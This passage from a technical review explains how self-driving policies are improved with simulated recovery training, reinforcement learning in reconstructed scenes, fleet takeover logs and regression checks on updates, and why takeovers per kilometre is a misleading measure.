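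| Own driving, shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Own driving, world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

This is unusually clear evidence on drift, and ranking the policies by open-loop error puts them in the wrong order. The world model was no better than shifted images here, although Goff and colleagues expect it to improve more with extra data and computing power. When the team forced the simulated car half a metre off its line, the generated video showed a smaller deviation. The model is also given the recording's future, which can distort the simulation. In one of the team's examples, a traffic light turned green to match what came later in the recording.

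Both self-trained policies went into openpilot, and 500 users drove with them over about two months. The one trained with shifted images was switched on for 48 per cent of the distance, and the one trained in the world model for 52 per cent, so people found them useful on real roads. The comparison didn't include the cloned policy. The shares also don't measure safety, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. The policies did only the steering, while a conventional controller controlled the speed and the distance to the car ahead.

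### Reinforcement learning in rebuilt scenes

Recovery labels teach the car to return to the human's path, so they are less useful when other paths are also good or when the mistake happened several seconds earlier. Reinforcement learning can handle both cases, because a penalty for a crash also counts against the actions that led to it. Gao, Liu and colleagues used this method in simplified reconstructions of takeovers, and two other projects have built scenes that look real.

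In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt risky clips of dense traffic from recorded drives using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that a computer can draw quickly from any viewpoint. A policy cloned from human driving then drives in these scenes and is penalised for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, or straying too far from the expert's path or heading. Any of these ends the attempt, because the images usually become unreliable afterwards. Training alternates between these penalties and ordinary imitation of human recordings, and the imitation keeps the driving smooth and humanlike. In rebuilt scenes it hadn't trained on, the policy's collision rate was about a third that of policies trained only by imitation.

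*World Engine* (2026) adds a search for the scenes most worth practising. The team runs a cloned policy on its own training recordings and picks out those in which its planned path hits something or leaves the road. It rebuilds these scenes, varies the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, and trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R-\lambda\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\Big].$$

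$R$ is the total reward for safety, comfort and progress. The second term measures how much the policy's choices differ from those of the original cloned policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. This penalty protects the ordinary driving skills that training on emergencies alone might erase.

The search found 5,340 difficult scenes in public data. On 288 other scenes, each four seconds long and chosen because the baseline tended to fail there, the team tested several ways of using the difficult scenes. The progress score measures how far the car gets along its route, and the overall score combines progress with safety.

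| Further training | Success rate | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloning only) | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Imitation on difficult recordings | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary recordings | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Reinforcement learning on difficult recordings | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| The policy's own driving in rebuilt scenes | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
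| The same with varied traffic (the full method) | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

Extra imitation of difficult scenes gained less than one percentage point, so showing the network the right action in an emergency wasn't enough. The full method succeeded in about 44 more scenes than cloning. The researchers estimate that cloning would need roughly ten times as much data to match it. They extrapolated this from datasets of at most 103,000 scenes, but the full method did beat a model cloned on more than twice as much recorded data.

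The team also applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which was already trained on 80,000 hours of driving. In the second stage, they mixed one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones, close to the 20 per cent share of takeover data that worked best for Gao, Liu and colleagues. In Huawei's own closed-loop tests, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5 per cent over 643 cases, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8 per cent in another set of 1,206 rare cases. Collisions with moving objects also fell by 13.2 per cent in nearly 11,000 common cases, so the extra training didn't make everyday driving worse.

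A road test in Shanghai covered about 200 kilometres. The new policy needed no takeovers, and the old one needed one after it accelerated towards a car merging into its lane. The test was too short to distinguish the two policies. If both averaged one takeover per 200 kilometres, each would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing such a test without a takeover.

The team did only one round. Further rounds tended to destabilise the smaller, 58-million-parameter research network, and the team does not yet know whether a larger network would remain stable. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that reinforcement learning inside its learned world model also lengthened the time to collision.

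### Traffic that doesn't react

In *RAD* and in Yin's simulator, the other road users replay their recorded movements regardless of what the learner does, which can cause collisions that wouldn't happen on a road. Suppose the learner changes lane 10 metres ahead of a car that is travelling 3 metres per second faster. The replayed car hits it 3.3 seconds later. A real driver could avoid this by slowing at only 0.45 metres per second squared, which takes little more than easing off the accelerator. Yin and colleagues found that some of their remaining failures were rear-end collisions of this kind. A policy that trains on such crashes will probably merge too timidly.

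Replay can also make a dangerous action look safe. If an oncoming driver in the recording stopped to let the original car past a parked van, the replayed driver stops at the same moment whatever the learner does, so the policy can learn to pull out without checking. Goff and colleagues call the general difficulty the counterfactual problem. Their shifted images assume a static scene, so they don't show how a neighbouring driver would have reacted to the car swerving towards them.

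A policy trained among unreactive traffic can still drive well among reactive traffic. In *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) assumed that nothing the car does affects its surroundings. This let them compute the value of every possible action at each point of a recording, and train a camera-based policy on those values. In CARLA, where other vehicles do react, the policy ranked first on the public leaderboard at the time. Its driving score was 25 per cent higher than the previous best, and it was trained on 40 times less data. Training on replayed traffic therefore seems to be a tolerable shortcut for much of driving.

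Testing on replayed traffic is a more serious limit on the evidence. *RAD*'s threefold reduction in collisions comes from scenes in which other drivers could not react to the car. *World Engine* varied the traffic with a generative model that responds to the car, which raised the success rate by 11 points. But the policy's progress score fell from 56.74 to 47.66, so some of the safety gain may have come from more cautious driving. *World Engine* also acknowledges that its traffic model is weakest for pedestrians and cyclists, whose reactions matter a great deal in a city.

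### What people still supply

Simulated corrections have largely replaced human ones for one task, teaching a car to get back into its lane. Bansal and colleagues' model went from no recoveries to 20 out of 20 without intervention, and comma.ai's policies passed every lane-centring test.

People still determine where a simulated correction should return the car. CAT-K and comma.ai's world model return it to wherever a human drove, including any bad habits in the recording. A planner or a reward instead relies on an engineer's list of what matters, which is always incomplete. For example, a reward that penalises only contact treats passing a parked van at half a metre the same as passing it at 1.1 metres. A driver who takes over because half a metre feels too close gives the car information that neither the penalty nor the simulator contains. *World Engine* lists hand-written rewards among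 its limitations for much the same reason.

People also find the failures that need correcting. *World Engine* can only rebuild a danger that some car has already recorded, and *ADAPS* had to crash on a curve before its policy could avoid an obstacle there. A safety driver can intervene the first time the car meets a new danger.

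## How are driving data and takeovers used in cars on the road?

Carmakers and robotaxi companies record far more driving than they can train on, so they search it for moments worth learning from. Takeovers are among the easiest to find because the driver marks them by intervening. Most public accounts of this work come from talks and engineering posts, which describe the process without measuring its effect. A few research papers also report tests.

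### What the companies describe

In an October 2025 keynote, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, said Tesla's fleet can provide 500 years of driving data a day, according to published notes on *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). That is about 4.4 million hours, ten times as much as Baniodeh and colleagues used in the largest of the scaling studies. Elluswamy called most of it boring, so the cars collect clips when particular events trigger a recording. According to Sawyer Merritt's summary of the talk, Tesla also tests new models by replaying past failures in simulation, where it can add a pedestrian or a car that cuts in. These claims come from Tesla, and outsiders can't check how much the triggered recording or the simulated tests improve the driving.

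Tesla has a particular reason to rely on selected data. It uses a single network to turn camera images into controls, instead of separate modules with hand-written rules, as wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) explains. Engineers can't fix a fault in such a network by editing a rule, so they usually have to change the training data or the objective.

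Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so they can't learn from driver takeovers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "Critic" models that provide some of the feedback a driver would. Large teacher models evaluate recorded driving and produce training signals for student models, which then search the logs for problem scenes and evaluate the driving in them. For events its cars have never encountered, Waymo (2026) generates camera and lidar data with a world model that was pretrained on a broad collection of videos before it was trained on driving logs. According to a later Waymo post (2026), its engineers also use a language model to give the driving system hints in unfamiliar situations, although the language model is too slow to control the car.

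The best public evidence for Waymo covers the whole service. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, with 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories of severity. Those figures don't show how much the Critic models contributed.

Chinese developers have published more about takeovers themselves. The table sets each described practice beside the test that supports it.

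| Developer | Practice | Public evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Clips recorded on triggers, past failures replayed | Statements in a talk |
| Waymo | Critic models search logs and grade driving | Crash rates for the whole service |
| comma.ai | Policies train on their own driving in simulation | 500 users drove with two such policies |
| Changan | Retraining on recorded takeovers | 587 rebuilt scenes |
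| Huawei | Practice in rebuilt dangerous scenes | Company simulations and about 200 km of road |
| Dongfeng (buses) | Retraining after each disengagement | Comparison with direct retraining on bus routes |

### One takeover, from the road to the retrained network

Ren and colleagues give the fullest account of how driving data and takeovers are used. Their method for repairing late corrections raised the success rate in rebuilt scenes. They treat takeover logs as feedback from a deployed model's driving on the road, and they cite Haohan Yang and co-authors' *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (*Nature Communications*, 2026) for this idea.

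When a driver or professional tester intervenes, the car saves a recording that begins 30 seconds earlier, so it must always keep the latest 30 seconds in memory. The recording includes the sensor data, the network's plans and the driver's actions. Software then discards recordings with missing sensor data or jumps in the car's path.

Software can also decide when to hand over control. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a learned model predicts the danger of the next few steps, and an expert takes over when the prediction exceeds a threshold. The threshold is

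$$\tau=\tau_{\max}-\rho\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}),$$

where $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1 as the surroundings become less familiar to the model. With limits of 0.6 and 0.2, a predicted danger of 0.4 causes no takeover if $\rho$ is 0.25, because the threshold is 0.5. If $\rho$ is 0.75, the threshold drops to 0.3 and the expert takes over. The same driving can therefore produce a takeover in one place and none in another.

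The next step is to find out why the takeover happened, because many takeovers have nothing to do with the policy. In a field experiment in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a rater who didn't know which controller was running classified seven takeovers of a slow test vehicle. Four came from errors in the plan and two from outside causes. The seventh came from a stale command, meaning the vehicle was still following an instruction based on an old camera image. In the first three takeovers, the image behind the current plan was between 1.6 and 2.6 seconds old. That matters little at walking pace, but a car at 15 metres a second covers 30 metres in two seconds. Training can't fix this delay, and retraining on all seven takeovers would correct the policy for three that its plans didn't cause.

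Professional safety operators can report why they took over. CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) reports that giving feedback on the vehicle's performance is part of their job in Singapore. *DTCCL* (2025), a method for autonomous buses, instead uses disengagements to update the driving policy without human supervision, training it to tell safe behaviour from unsafe. Planning performance was 48.6 per cent better than with direct retraining on the same kind of data, but this figure doesn't measure the improvement over the policy before retraining.

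Engineers then choose a target for the network to learn from the recording. Ren and colleagues compared their own target with several simpler ones, and the results show why a total can be misleading.

| Training target or method | Success rate, all 587 scenes | Success rate, 245 cut-in scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy, no retraining | 70.87% | 86.94% |
| Recorded path, adjusted to fixed costs and limits | 71.89% | 81.63% |
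| Path chosen by fixed rules | 75.13% | 86.12% |
| Recorded path | 75.30% | 84.90% |
| No fixed target, direct training on the learned score | 77.34% | 88.16% |
| Recorded path, selectively replaced | 81.60% | 92.65% |

Compared with the deployed policy, adjusting the recorded path to a fixed cost function increased the number of scenes passed by six overall but reduced the number of cut-in scenes passed by 13. A company that looked only at the total would have released a car that handled cut-ins worse.

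Ren and colleagues retrained only the layers that produce and choose the planned path, in two passes through the data. The rest of the 140-million-parameter network stayed fixed, which protects its ability to detect other road users but also means that the update can't help the car detect things it had missed. They plan to extend the retraining to the whole network.

### Checking that an update hasn't broken anything

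Training a driving policy on one failure can make it worse at other tasks, and hand-written fixes can do the same. Cao, Li and colleagues warned in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case* (2022) that a rule added to fix one disengagement may conflict with other driving functions. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (2023) proposed a method meant to guarantee that further training never makes the policy worse.

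In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested how often ordinary updates fall short of this. They updated two trained planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group after another, then compared each with its original version on 56 simulated scenes. The score runs from 0 to 1. "Lost" counts the scenes that the original passed and the updated planner failed, and "gained" counts the reverse.

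| Update | PlanTF: score | PlanTF: lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: score | Diffusion Planner: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | – | 0.823 | – |
| Whole network | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Small added layers only | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Added layers, with stored examples from earlier groups | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Added layers, with updates limited to protect earlier groups | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

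No update measurably beat the planner it was meant to improve. Diffusion Planner's tiny gains disappeared on a larger set of 720 scenes, where every updated planner tested scored below the original. Measuring only open-loop error would have missed much of this, because it improved in 6 of 12 PlanTF runs even though the closed-loop score fell in all 12.

A common measure of forgetting would not have shown the loss either, because it compares the final network with the network just after it learned each group. If the original planner passes 80 per cent of left turns, and the network passes 60 per cent both just after training on them and at the end, measured forgetting is zero, although the car is 20 points worse at left turns than the one already on the road.

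Li and colleagues used recordings of ordinary driving instead of takeovers, and they trained on one group at a time, which is a harsh schedule. When they trained on all seven groups together, the planners regained much of the lost performance but still didn't beat the originals. Their result is a good reason to compare every update with the version in service, scene by scene, but it doesn't show that takeover data can't help. In Ren's tests, the retrained policy did clearly better than the deployed one.

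Ren and colleagues say a carmaker could send their update to cars over the air, but their evidence goes no further than the rebuilt scenes. Such updates also carry a risk. Wu Yuli (2026), in *清华教授李骏：自动驾驶要保证全生命周期持续安全*, reports several cases in the industry where cars passed their factory tests but later updates changed how they made driving decisions. At an industry forum in July 2026, Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, argued that carmakers will have to keep proving that a car is safe throughout its life. China plans to introduce a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721, on 1 July 2027.

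### Road tests before and after retraining

Published road comparisons are small. Kelly and colleagues drove about a kilometre with each policy, and the Shanghai test in *World Engine* covered about 200 kilometres. Hu and colleagues repeated driving and retraining over nine cycles, but they used a ground robot, and a robot bumping into boxes is a poor guide to how a car would perform in traffic.

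A useful comparison needs far more distance. Suppose the old policy needs one takeover every 200 kilometres and the new one needs one every 400. After driving 6,000 kilometres with each, a team would expect about 30 takeovers with the old policy and 15 with the new one. If two equally good policies had 45 takeovers between them, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

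### Why takeovers per kilometre are a poor measure

Driving a longer distance reduces random variation in the takeover rate, but the rate still depends on the people and roads involved. A falling rate is therefore weak evidence that training has converged.

Owners choose where to switch the system on, so the takeover rate can change even when the software doesn't. Suppose a car needs five takeovers per 100 kilometres in cities and 0.5 on motorways. If owners use the system for equal distances on both, the average is 2.75. If they get frustrated with it in cities and the city share drops to 20 per cent, the average falls to 1.4. An update that persuaded them to use it in cities as much as before would return the average to 2.75 and look like a failure. Greater use, which comma.ai measured for its two policies, may indicate a better policy, but it can also mean that owners are using the system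 on harder roads.

Drivers also differ widely in how long they need to regain control, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). A fleet will record more takeovers when many cautious owners join and fewer when cautious owners stop using the system. The rate also depends on what counts as a takeover. Wang and Zhou kept only 38 per cent of their takeovers after removing those with ordinary or unclear reasons, so their unfiltered rate would have been 2.6 times as high.

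Trust is the most dangerous influence on the takeover rate, because it lowers the rate while the car keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose a car passes parked vehicles too closely ten times per 100 kilometres. A new owner intervenes in eight of those cases, but after six months in only three. The takeover rate has dropped by more than 60 per cent, although the car's driving is no safer. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, make the general point that fewer interventions may cut costs, but withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe.

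Developers can avoid some of this by reporting a separate rate for each type of road and comparing software versions with the same drivers on the same routes. In the example above, the separate rates stay at 5 and 0.5 whatever the owners do. Replaying a fixed set of past takeovers with each new version removes the driver from the comparison, but it can't reveal new kinds of failure.

### Keeping human and autonomous driving apart in the logs

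Fleet recordings mix driving by people with driving by earlier versions of the policy, so a new policy trained to imitate all of them partly copies the old one. Suppose people leave 1.1 metres beside a parked van, the policy leaves 0.5, and the policy drives 90 per cent of the recorded passes. If the new policy is trained with squared error, it will leave 0.56 metres, the average of all the passes. Repeating this with fresh recordings after each update would take seven updates to close half of the gap, whereas training only on the human passes would close the whole gap in one.

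Logs that mix human and automated driving also make open-loop tests unreliable. A policy that predicts the path its own previous version drove will have a very low error, even if that version drove badly.

The moment of takeover has to be marked exactly because a target that starts shortly before it includes both the system's driving and the human's. Ren's six-second targets mix the two in up to 60 frames per takeover, or 670,000 frames in all, about a sixth of the dataset.

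Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, argue that people's behaviour changes over the course of a takeover, so models of ordinary driving don't describe it. Driving logs should therefore label the first seconds after a person takes over as recovery, even if the later ones are ordinary driving again.

A single on/off marker is not enough for systems that share control. When a policy steers and a separate controller sets the speed, as in comma.ai's tests, a driver who presses the accelerator corrects the speed but not the steering. The log should therefore record who controlled the wheel and who controlled the pedals at every moment, along with the software version and the plan the driver rejected. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, each takeover record also includes the age of the image used to make the plan. Without it,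 an engineer could easily mistake a delayed command for a bad decision.
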